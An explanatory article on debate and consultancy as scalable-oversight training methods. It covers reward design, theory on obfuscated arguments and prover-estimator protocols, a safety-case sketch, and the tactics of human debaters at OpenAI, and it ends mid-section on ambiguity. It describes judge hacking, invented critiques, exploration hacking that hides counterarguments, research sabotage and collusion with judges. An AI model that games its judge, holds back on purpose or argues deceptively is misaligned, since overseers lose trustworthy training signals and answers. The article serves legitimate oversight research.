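# Strategies that AI models learn when trained by debate

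## How debate and consultancy train a model

Debate is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems on questions whose answers their supervisors cannot check unaided. Two models argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and training rewards the model that convinces the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, proposed the idea. In consultancy, a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. Both methods reward a model for persuading the judge. The model may learn to do this by finding better answers and real flaws, or by exploiting the judge's errors, and experiments are needed to find out which of these training encourages.

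### The supervision problem

People can demonstrate some tasks, and a model can learn these by imitation. People cannot perform other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, but can recognise a good result. For a third kind of task, they cannot assess the result either. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is correct, and so has no sound basis for rewarding it. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks of this third kind.

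Debate adds a second model to help the judge. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska, and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could not have ranked every destination on earth but can probably decide whether the passport would arrive in time. The hope that debate will help the judge depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

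### Where the reward comes from

Debate is a variation on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights (its internal parameters) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank outputs, and developers train a second model to imitate those judgments and score the first model's outputs. Michael and colleagues note that if the people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this method trains a model only to sound truthful.

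Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human scores with scores from an AI judge. It is cheap and works on tasks that have no answer key. A developer might, for instance, use last year's model to judge this year's. The new model then learns from a judge that makes systematic errors and may be less capable than the new model.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not need a judge. A program compares the model's final answer with a known correct one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. There is little reason to hold a debate when the correct answers are known, so experimenters use RLVR mainly as an approximate upper limit, showing how much the same model could improve with perfect grading.

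In preference training, the experimenter samples two outputs for the same prompt, finds out which one the judge prefers, and raises its probability relative to the other's, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The usual algorithm is direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) adapts DPO so that the size of the judge's preference also counts. If r₁ and r₂ are the judge's expected final confidence in a debater after each of two alternative speeches, the model is trained to prefer the first speech with probability 1/(1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂))). With γ = 7, the paper's setting for debate, expected confidences of 0.7 and 0.5 give a target preference of about 80% for the first speech.

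### One training step

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate set-up at Google DeepMind. Each training step begins with a mathematics question. One copy of the model, the proposer, reasons in private and then writes a solution ending in a final answer. A second copy, the critic, reads the question and the visible solution and writes a critique. A smaller model, the judge, reads the question, solution and critique and decides whether the proposer wins. The judge is instructed to rule on the final answer, not the quality of the reasoning.

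The judge votes eight times on the same exchange because its verdicts vary from sample to sample. Each debater's reward is its share of the votes, so one side can gain only if the other loses. If six of the eight votes go to the proposer, the proposer earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A debater also loses some reward for exceeding the word limit on critiques and rebuttals or for breaking the required format.

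The training algorithm then updates the model by comparing alternative responses, so the experimenters hold the earlier turns fixed and sample several responses at one point in the exchange. Suppose four critiques of the same solution score 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, for an average of 0.25. A typical algorithm would make the second critique more likely, make the fourth less likely, and leave the other two roughly unchanged. This calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if the solution was right and the second critique won its votes with an invented fault, the update makes the model more likely to invent faults.

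The proposer and critic share one set of weights and differ only in their prompts, an arrangement known as self-play. This keeps the two sides evenly matched as the model improves. Self-play produced superhuman programs for Go, though OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the debate proposal, *AI safety via debate*, states that no theory guarantees self-play will reach optimal play in debate.

The judge is "frozen", meaning that it does not change during training, so the model being trained can exploit the judge's mistakes throughout. In 2023, Anthropic, another AI company, instead trained a judge alongside the debaters, using questions with known answers. That may produce a better judge, but it requires known answers, which will be missing for the questions debate is meant for.

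Payoffs can also be calculated in other ways. In Anthropic's version, the winner received the difference between the judge's raw scores for the two answers, and the loser lost the same amount. Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters by the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their side, so a debater lost one point each time that probability halved. The choice matters because a simple win-or-lose payoff encourages a debater who is behind to gamble. Irving and colleagues point out that the debater might gamble by searching for a subtle, overlooked argument or by lying.

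### Training a model, or only asking it to argue

After training, the model can answer questions without a debate, and the developer hopes it will still tend to give defensible answers. Debate can also be used only when answering questions, in which case two models with fixed weights argue and the judge reads the transcript and decides. Much of the experimental literature before 2026 studies this second use, including *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024).

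Such experiments test whether arguments help a judge. They cannot show what a model would learn from being rewarded over thousands of debates, because its weights are never updated and it could already produce every tactic in the transcripts. In best-of-N sampling, the experimenter draws N outputs and keeps the one the judge likes best. This applies some pressure to persuade and takes far less compute than training, but it can only select among things the model already says.

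### Design choices that shape what pays

The most important choice is probably whether debaters pick the answers they defend. In assigned debate, the experimenter gives each debater one of two answers, so one debater always defends a false answer. This guarantees a disagreement and shows how well the same model does on the true and the false side. But training can improve only how the model argues, because it never picks an answer. The original proposal let both debaters choose, even the same answer, so that neither would have to lie. Other designs fall between these two. In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer it believes and the other must oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) lets the critic agree with the proposer, which makes the critic more of a checker than an advocate.

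A debate can be about two proposals or one. With two, the judge only has to decide which is better, but two copies of the same model will often give the same answer, leaving them nothing of substance to argue about. Having a critic challenge a single proposal avoids this problem, but when the proposal is correct, a critic that is rewarded for getting it rejected has no honest way to win.

Turn order also matters. Debaters who take turns can answer each other, but the last speaker can make an accusation that nobody can rebut. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous statements, two debates with the order reversed, or a handicap like the one used in Go. If the proposer can rebut the critique, the proposer gets the last word instead of the critic. In Anthropic's 2023 experiment, neither debater saw the other's argument, because earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents.

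Most recent set-ups let debaters reason in private before they speak. This lets a critic check whether a suspected error is real before taking a position, but it also hides any plan to bluff from the judge. By contrast, Irving and colleagues had earlier suggested giving each debater access to the other's internal activations, which would make a deliberate lie trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

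Experiments also differ in how the judge is disadvantaged. In many, the judge lacks information because the debaters have read a long story that the judge has not. A program marks each quotation that appears word for word in the text, so the judge knows which quotations are real, though a real quotation can still mislead through what it leaves out. In other experiments, the judge sees the same mathematics problem or computer program as the debaters but is less skilled at the task. Elasky and colleagues observe that success in the first setting may come more from retrieving evidence than from better checking, so results there may not carry over to the second.

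### Assigned and open consultancy

In assigned consultancy a model must defend an answer that the experimenter picked, which is wrong half the time. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of RLHF, with the dishonesty that might creep into ordinary training put in on purpose. Judge accuracy then follows from two numbers, the consultant's win rate when its answer is true (t) and when it is false (f):

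judge accuracy = (t + 1 − f) / 2

Suppose a consultant argues for a true answer half the time and a false one the other half. If it convinces the judge 90% of the time when its answer is true and 50% of the time when it is false, the judge is right 70% of the time. If it always convinces the judge, the judge is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Persuasion that works equally well for true and false answers therefore does not make the judge more accurate.

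In open consultancy, the model chooses its answer and then argues for it. This is much closer to ordinary training from feedback, and with an AI judge supplying the reward it amounts to RLAIF. A judge who accepts every answer is exactly as accurate as the consultant, so if the consultant is right 80% of the time, so is the judge. The two baselines are therefore not interchangeable, and beating assigned consultancy is little evidence that debate improves on current practice. Kenton and colleagues call the assigned version a weak baseline. Arnesen and colleagues add a variant called double consultancy, which shows the judge two consultants arguing for opposing answers side by side. Neither has seen the other's speech, so comparing this with debate isolates the effect of rebuttal.

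Outside training, a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the position of a judge in consultancy, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes.

### Three measures that can part company

Win rate is how often a debater or consultant convinces the judge. Judge accuracy is how often the verdict matches the truth. Proposer accuracy is how often the proposer's answer is correct, whether or not the judge accepts it. Training directly raises only win rate. The invented figures below describe a proposer that answers 100 questions at three points in training.

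| Checkpoint | Correct answers (proposer accuracy) | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 60 | 48 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 60% | 76% |
| Late, proposer exploits the judge | 50 | 48 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 86% | 60% |
| Late, critic exploits the judge | 70 | 28 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 30% | 56% |

In the second row, the proposer has become far more convincing but is right less often. A developer without an answer key would see only the 86% and might conclude that training was going well. In the third row, the critic has learned to convince the judge to reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are poor, yet the proposer has improved, which can happen if the judge still accepts correct answers somewhat more often than wrong ones.

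Whether the judge's accuracy or the proposer's matters more depends on what debate is used for. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate as a training signal, targets proposer accuracy because the proposer is the model people would use after training. Michael drew the same distinction in 2024, writing that experiments had shown supervisors becoming more accurate but had not yet shown this for the models. The type of error the judge makes also matters. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward.

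Accuracy can also overstate a judge's skill. If the proposer is right nine times in ten, a judge who accepts everything scores 90%. Kenton and colleagues therefore use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely verdicts match the truth, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. The coefficient is 0.50 in the first row of the table, 0.29 in the second and 0.33 in the third.

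They detect judge hacking by looking for a fall of this kind during training. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a trained system pursues its score at the expense of what the score was supposed to measure. A proposer may make a wrong answer look convincing, and a critic may write spurious critiques, which attack a correct answer for invented or irrelevant faults.

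### How researchers detect a learned strategy

A learned strategy is a pattern in a model's arguments that becomes more common over training because it earned reward. It need not be intentional. To check whether a pattern has become more common, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

The obvious way to find out which strategies a model has learned is to read transcripts. For Anthropic's 2023 update, a researcher read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them. Reading can reveal tactics that nobody thought to look for, but it is slow and the sample is small. Counting is more reliable once researchers know what to count. Arnesen and colleagues counted the quoted words in each speech and calculated the share of quotations that the speaker had already used, to see whether their models were presenting more evidence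 or repeating themselves.

Win rates in self-play are a poor measure of progress because they can stay the same while both sides change. Researchers therefore play checkpoints from different stages of training against each other. If a late critic beats an early proposer more often than an early critic did, the critic has learned something. Researchers can use the results of many such pairings to calculate Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 100-point lead predicts a win about 64% of the time. The rating measures how persuasive a debater is but doesn't show why.

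The best way to check whether an argument exploits the judge used in training may be to try it on other judges. If it persuades only the training judge, it is probably exploiting a quirk of that model. An argument that persuades several judges is more likely to have some merit, but language models share weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers, and a tactic that exploits a shared weakness would also pass the test.

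## What theory predicts debaters will do

Theorists treat debate as a game and ask which strategies would earn the most reward if both debaters played well. In 2018 their answer was honesty, but in 2020 researchers described a dishonest strategy that an honest opponent cannot beat with a reasonable amount of computation. Since then, theorists have spent much of their effort trying to change the rules so that this strategy is no longer rewarded.

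### The argument that honesty wins

The argument begins with the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. A liar has to defend a false answer against every objection, while the opponent only has to find one that the liar can't answer. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

The judge must also be able to decide the last point in dispute. The argument has to end in something the judge can check and a debater can't fake, though the judge doesn't need to understand the whole question. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin flip. Debating whether the coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever shows it to the judge.

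Even if both of these conditions hold, a model will become honest only if training finds the strategies that win. The hope is that self-play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy. Irving and colleagues hope that in every such equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training would also have to stay at that equilibrium, and they describe one way it could fail to. The debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then start losing to occasional dishonest arguments.

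The holiday debate shows how the conditions fit together. It is one path through a game tree, in which each statement allows a set of possible replies. The path starts with Alaska, followed by Bali and the passport objection, and ends with the reply about expedited passports.

Game theorists solve such a tree by working backward from the last move. Suppose the trip is two months away and the expedited service works as described. The judge can check this, so the passport objection fails. A debater who foresees the reply gains nothing by raising the objection, so Bali beats Alaska, and the first debater should have opened with something better than Alaska. If the passport office has suspended its expedited service, the objection succeeds, and the second debater should not propose Bali. In both cases a fact about passports affects which destination a strong debater proposes, even if nobody mentions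 passports. This is why debate training could improve a model's answers as well as its arguments.

The judge may switch between Alaska and Bali after each statement, so stopping the debate too early can produce the wrong verdict. In the original proposal, the debate continues until one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement would change the judge's mind. A debater who changes position also loses. If the first debater responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, it has failed to defend Alaska. Irving and colleagues are describing debaters at the end of training, who should have opened with their best answer, whereas people in an ordinary discussion learn from each other and change their minds.

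### What the complexity result proves

Irving and colleagues also prove a theorem about which questions a judge can answer with the help of debate. They replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n (n² or n³, for example, but not 2ⁿ). Alone, this judge can answer only the questions in a class called P. If a model supplies a solution and the judge checks it, the two together can handle NP, which includes puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Adding an objection to the solution takes them one level beyond NP, and each additional turn adds another level. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, optimal debate can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount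 of memory and unlimited time.

Counting primes is one example. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose the proposer says there are 169. The rules also make it say how many of these are below 500. The true number is 95. If it says 95, it is claiming 74 primes in the upper half, where there are only 73. If it says 96, the lie is in the lower half. The critic points to the half with the wrong count, and the proposer has to split that half the same way. After about ten rounds they reach a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For numbers up to 10³⁰ the debate would take about 100 rounds, though nobody could check that many numbers one by one.

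The theorem assumes a judge who follows a fixed procedure suited to the problem and never gets the final question wrong, which isn't true of human judges. The theorem also puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In the prime example, the critic has to know how many primes each half contains to tell which half to attack. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

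### Obfuscated arguments

In practice, a critic may know that an answer is wrong without knowing where the argument for it goes wrong. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could exploit this by making obfuscated arguments, a problem they had noticed in debates between people. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, with a few flawed steps that neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

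They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater says that it is prime and supports this with two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims must be false. If it could reliably tell which, it could find the factors, and that would take far more computation than any debater has.

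Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps, exactly one of which is false. The critic repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining argument to examine, and after ten choices the judge checks the one step that is left. A critic who knows where the flaw is will always reach it, but one who has to guess has an even chance of choosing the correct half each time, and so a (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 chance of reaching the flaw. A dishonest proposer therefore wins 99.9% of debates against a guessing critic. An honest proposer with a sound argument of the same length wins 100%, so honesty is rewarded barely more than lying. Even a judge who checked 100 different steps would find the flaw only about 10% of the time, and a 95% chance would require checking 973.

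The judge could instead side with any critic who says there must be a mistake somewhere. This would defeat obfuscated arguments, but it would also let a dishonest critic defeat a long argument that is correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is probably sound, and another who says it probably contains an error. Checking a few steps is unlikely to tell the judge which case it is, because almost every step of a dishonest argument is correct, as is every step of an honest one.

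Barnes and Christiano looked for other ways to tell obfuscated arguments from honest ones. Obfuscated arguments are long and depend on many steps all being true, but the same can be true of honest arguments about hard questions. A dishonest argument also doesn't reflect how the debater reached its answer, but an honest expert who relied on intuition would also have to construct a different argument for a layperson. The factoring example might not fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that a mistake in the proof of the primality test would be much easier to find than a factor. They found no similar way to expose obfuscated arguments on the physics questions they studied. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on an individual step, a requirement they considered probably unreasonable.

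A debater can construct an obfuscated argument without knowing where the flaw is. It picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, either it is defending something true or it has accumulated enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Training that rewards arguments for sounding plausible at every step might therefore produce obfuscated arguments even in a model with no plan to deceive.

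Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power. These include conclusions supported by arguments that are small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough to survive a few. Later theorists built on the second kind of argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to stop zooming in on parts of the argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest side can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. The drawback, according to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), is that the debaters must write out the full argument. A model defending a piece of software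 would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

The 2025 paper keeps the zooming-in but changes the critic's job. The critic becomes an "estimator", who only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The proposer, or "prover", decides which claim to examine next and earns reward by showing that the estimator's probabilities are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

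1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer at random using this probability, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
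4. The protocol draws one combination at random using these probabilities and works out whether the original claim would be true. The difference between this result and the earlier estimate is the prover's gain if it named the right direction, and its loss if it named the wrong one. The estimator's payoff is the reverse.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim with higher stakes.
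6. At the last level a human judge rules on a claim simple enough to check directly, and this ruling takes the place of the random draw.

Suppose the estimator gives a claim a 60% chance of being true, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 90%. A prover who says the 60% estimate is too low gains 0.3 on average, before any adjustment for the stakes.

Now consider an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, which makes the main claim false, and neither debater knows which one it is. The estimator gives the main claim a probability of 0. It then says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Every random draw contains one false subclaim, so the main claim always comes out false, as the estimator predicted, and the prover gains nothing. The prover then picks a subclaim, which the estimator considers 90% likely, and says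 that this is too low. If the judge rules on it immediately, the prover gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The same prover would have won an ordinary debate 90% of the time, but here it breaks even, and the estimator doesn't have to find the flaw.

But a dishonest estimator can do the same to a correct argument. If all ten subclaims are true, it can still claim that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Each estimate is then only 0.1 away from the truth, so an honest prover can't gain much by challenging it. If each subclaim splits into ten more, the estimator can divide the 10% doubt among them, and the error in each estimate falls to 0.01 at the second level and 0.001 at the third. The honest prover still earns some reward, but the difference soon becomes too small to train on.

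Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with this by requiring arguments to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's truth value changes with a probability of at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

The ten-step argument has ρ = 10, because a 10% chance of error in each subclaim can be enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty. An example of a more stable argument is the claim that most studies support a drug. If 40 out of 60 studies support it, ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That is a 25% chance of error for each, so ρ = 4. With 400 supportive studies out of 600, ρ would still be 4.

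Stability means that the estimator incurs a large penalty for denying a true claim. To claim that most studies do not support the drug, it would have to give at least one of the supportive studies a probability of 75% or less. The honest prover can pick that study, call the estimate too low, and gain at least 0.25 when the judge confirms the study. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round so that this late gain outweighs any earlier losses.

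The resulting theorem shows that a prover that knows the answers to its own subclaims and has a stable argument can expect a positive payoff from telling the truth, whatever the estimator does. It also shows that for any prover, there is an estimator that needs only moderately more computation and limits the prover's average payoff to an amount roughly proportional to how often its answers are correct. The prover's reward is therefore tied to its accuracy, unlike ordinary win rates.

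If the prover has no stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even when the claim is true. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore expect training to favour stable arguments, which would mean relying on many pieces of evidence instead of a delicate chain of reasoning. Mathematical proofs are a problem because one bad step can ruin a proof, so the researchers suggest requiring machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest.

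However, the estimator may need far more than "moderately more computation." With q subclaims at each level, the bound on its computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. A practical estimator might need much less, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The proof also constructs the estimator using a procedure that needs the true answers, so nobody could run that procedure in practice. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but researchers have only begun to test whether training can find one.

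A more basic problem with the first version of the paper was that its definition of stability broke the main theorem. Co-authors Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition given above.

### A protocol that makes honesty a dominant strategy

The corrected theorem guarantees a good estimator for each dishonest prover, but a different prover may require a different estimator, which remains a difficulty for training. This kind of solution, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. The theorem also holds only on average, so a dishonest answer might still win on a particular question.

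*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol without these weaknesses. Each debater does best by being honest no matter what the other does (honesty is a dominant strategy), and this guarantee holds for every individual question. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic then either shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the proposer loses immediately, or picks a subclaim to debate next. A human judge rules on the last subclaim.

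Suppose the proposer says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some statistical assumption. If most papers do not support it, the proposer must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. The critic can pick at random from the two-thirds that the proposer counted as supportive, and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of picking one that the proposer got wrong. If the proposer relied on 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under this protocol, the critic can instead win by objecting that the claim is too sensitive.

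The 1/4 is the inverse of ρ, which is 4 for this argument, as it was for the drug studies. The chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level of the debate. With three levels it is at least (1/4)³ = 1/64, so about 190 debates on the same question would give a 95% chance of catching the lie at least once. That takes far less work than searching the whole argument, which could have nearly a million end points if each claim had 99 subclaims. But a liar could still win 63 out of 64 debates, so a developer would probably have to run many debates per question, or penalise a proposer heavily when the critic catches it lying.

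Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning debaters can ask for a ruling but can't assume anything about how people make it. For an argument with d levels, the number of rulings needed to find a flaw must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. To supervise more delicate arguments, theorists would have to make assumptions about human judgement.

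### Whether debaters can learn the winning strategy

Even a dominant strategy is only useful if the debaters can find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (November 2026), Lechner, Pathak and colleagues argue that earlier theory largely ignored this. It usually analysed a game in which the debaters already know how the judge decides, whereas in training they have to work this out from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues also expect that a superhuman AI's advantage would come mostly from having learned things that people have not, rather than from raw computing power. If so, theorems about debaters with enormous computing power may miss what matters most.

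In Lechner and colleagues' model, the debaters face a series of yes-or-no questions. They know a set of possible judges but not which one they have. On each question, the proposer gives an answer and the two sides argue. Both sides then see the judge's verdict but never the correct answer. The researchers count how many of the proposer's answers are wrong.

Theoretical work has found cases in which debaters who oppose each other can't learn the correct answers at all, but debaters who cooperate can learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A cooperative critic still raises relevant objections, but to help the judge reach the right verdict. One plausible reading is that a critic who only wants to win has no incentive to make the verdict informative. The finding goes against the basic intuition behind debate, that the contest is supposed to produce the truth.

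The analysis also covers a judge who sometimes makes mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct label after each guess, some wrong labels cause only a limited number of extra mistakes, and over time the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels. In debate, wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. For any number d greater than 1, there are problems that the debaters could learn with d mistakes if the judge were perfect, but on which k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. If d is 20, each wrong verdict could lead to something like 20 wrong answers.

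Lechner and colleagues constructed these cases mathematically, and nobody knows how often language models would encounter anything similar. But the cases mean that a developer can't assume training will find an honest winning strategy just because one exists, or that a judge who is nearly always right will produce a model that is nearly always right.

### What a safety case would have to assume

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tries to set out everything a developer would need to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. This one is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. It is based on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished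 at the time.

One of the three key assumptions Buhl and colleagues list is that the debaters explore enough during training to find the best strategies. A model might deliberately avoid some of these strategies, which they call exploration hacking. For example, it might hide a good counterargument from people by never using it, so training would never reinforce it. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, and regard it as a major gap. One of their ideas is to keep the prover fixed and train the estimator further against it. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, that would be some evidence that the prover was not holding back.

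Another assumption is that obfuscated arguments don't win. For prover-estimator debate this depends on stability, and Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of stability blank. They also point out that the protocol might miss a prover who defines the same term differently in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks correct but the argument as a whole is invalid. A judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice. Some true claims may also have no convincing step-by-step argument, which would make them hard for an honest prover to defend. Buhl and colleagues think this could be especially common in AI research, where good judgement about what to try next often comes from experience.

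Buhl and colleagues also assume that human judgements are good enough. Random errors should average out over training, but systematic errors would keep rewarding the same wrong answers. Most of the judgements would come from a model trained to imitate people, so the developer would have to show that this model imitates them accurately and isn't colluding with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be among the hardest parts of the safety case.

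Even if all three assumptions held, the debaters would have to get close to the best equilibrium, and ordinary training might get stuck before they do. The model would also have to stay honest after training, so Buhl and colleagues propose continuing to debate its answers and retrain it while the company uses it. A small share of its answers would still be wrong, so they restrict the sketch to uses in which a few errors can't do serious harm. They don't think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument on this basis, but they are hopeful that better techniques would help.

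Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, is much less hopeful about the whole enterprise. He debated Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. In *Transcript*, the LessWrong user gustaf (2026) records Yudkowsky's view that current human institutions, or anything close to them, cannot achieve "superalignment", the alignment of superhuman AI. Irving, now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution, indicated strong disagreement. The theorems can't settle this dispute because they assume a reliable judge and successful training. Someone who doubts that people can provide either could accept every proof and still agree with Yudkowsky.

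Experiments could show whether trained debaters obfuscate, but Irving considers most scalable oversight experiments since the original paper too underpowered to detect the problem. If he is right, the absence of obfuscated arguments in those experiments is weak evidence about whether stronger debaters would use them. Irving hopes for new datasets designed to reveal such arguments and for more experiments with human participants.

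## Tactics that human debaters found

In the second half of 2019, before language models could argue well, a team at OpenAI had people stand in for them and debate hard questions in front of less knowledgeable judges. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare training a model on laypeople's ratings to paying a physicist according to how good each answer looks to a layperson, a scheme that encourages lazy or wrong answers. Rules that get honest answers out of human experts might also work on models. If no such rules exist, models will probably be hard to supervise too.

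### Physics debates at OpenAI

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but confuse most people. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

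In the first debates, the two sides exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right. An honest debater is supposed to win by drawing attention to the flaw in the other side's argument, but dishonest debaters often kept attention away from it.

One tactic was to evade questions. In a debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the iceberg melted if its ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand, then asked a different question. Judges lost track of which points each side had answered, and the debaters often repeated their most appealing arguments.

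The team responded by making each round narrower than the one before. Both debaters support their side with two to four claims, in 250 characters or fewer, and then object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round, which makes a disputed point much harder to ignore. Whoever wins the final round wins the debate.

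Dishonest debaters also controlled how the judge thought about the problem. They broke it down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. If the honest debater spent the whole debate attacking this breakdown, the judge never heard a better one. The new rules therefore had both sides present their cases at the same time and then attack each other's.

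For a while, a random draw decided which side chose the subject of the next round. A dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever they won the draw, so the debate might never reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. The researchers therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the subject. If neither side was willing to, the debate ended.

Narrow rounds made misleading implications harder to answer. For example, when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside melts, the water level stays the same, because the ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the meltwater fills exactly that space. A dishonest debater could suggest that the level falls by truthfully saying that the bubble takes up space under the water and that the air escapes when the ice melts. The honest debater can't win by disputing either claim, since both are true. The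 researchers solved this by adding a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have just said. The honest debater can make this question the subject of the next round and explain why the true claims are misleading.

Debaters could win by exaggerating their confidence, so the researchers switched to a logarithmic score, like the one Michael and colleagues later used. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the other says 99.99%. If the debater whose estimate is closer to the truth wins, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Under the logarithmic score, the exaggerator gains about 0.03 points when the claim is true and loses about 7.6 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.12.

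### Questioning an earlier copy of the opponent

Ambiguity was harder to deal with. In another iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that when trapped air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice together with the air. The ice alone does push aside more water once the air has gone, but the tub doesn't overflow, because the total amount of water pushed aside has not changed. The dishonest debater could say that "the iceberg" meant the ice alone if the honest debater disputed the first claim, and the ice together with the air if the honest debater disputed the overflow.

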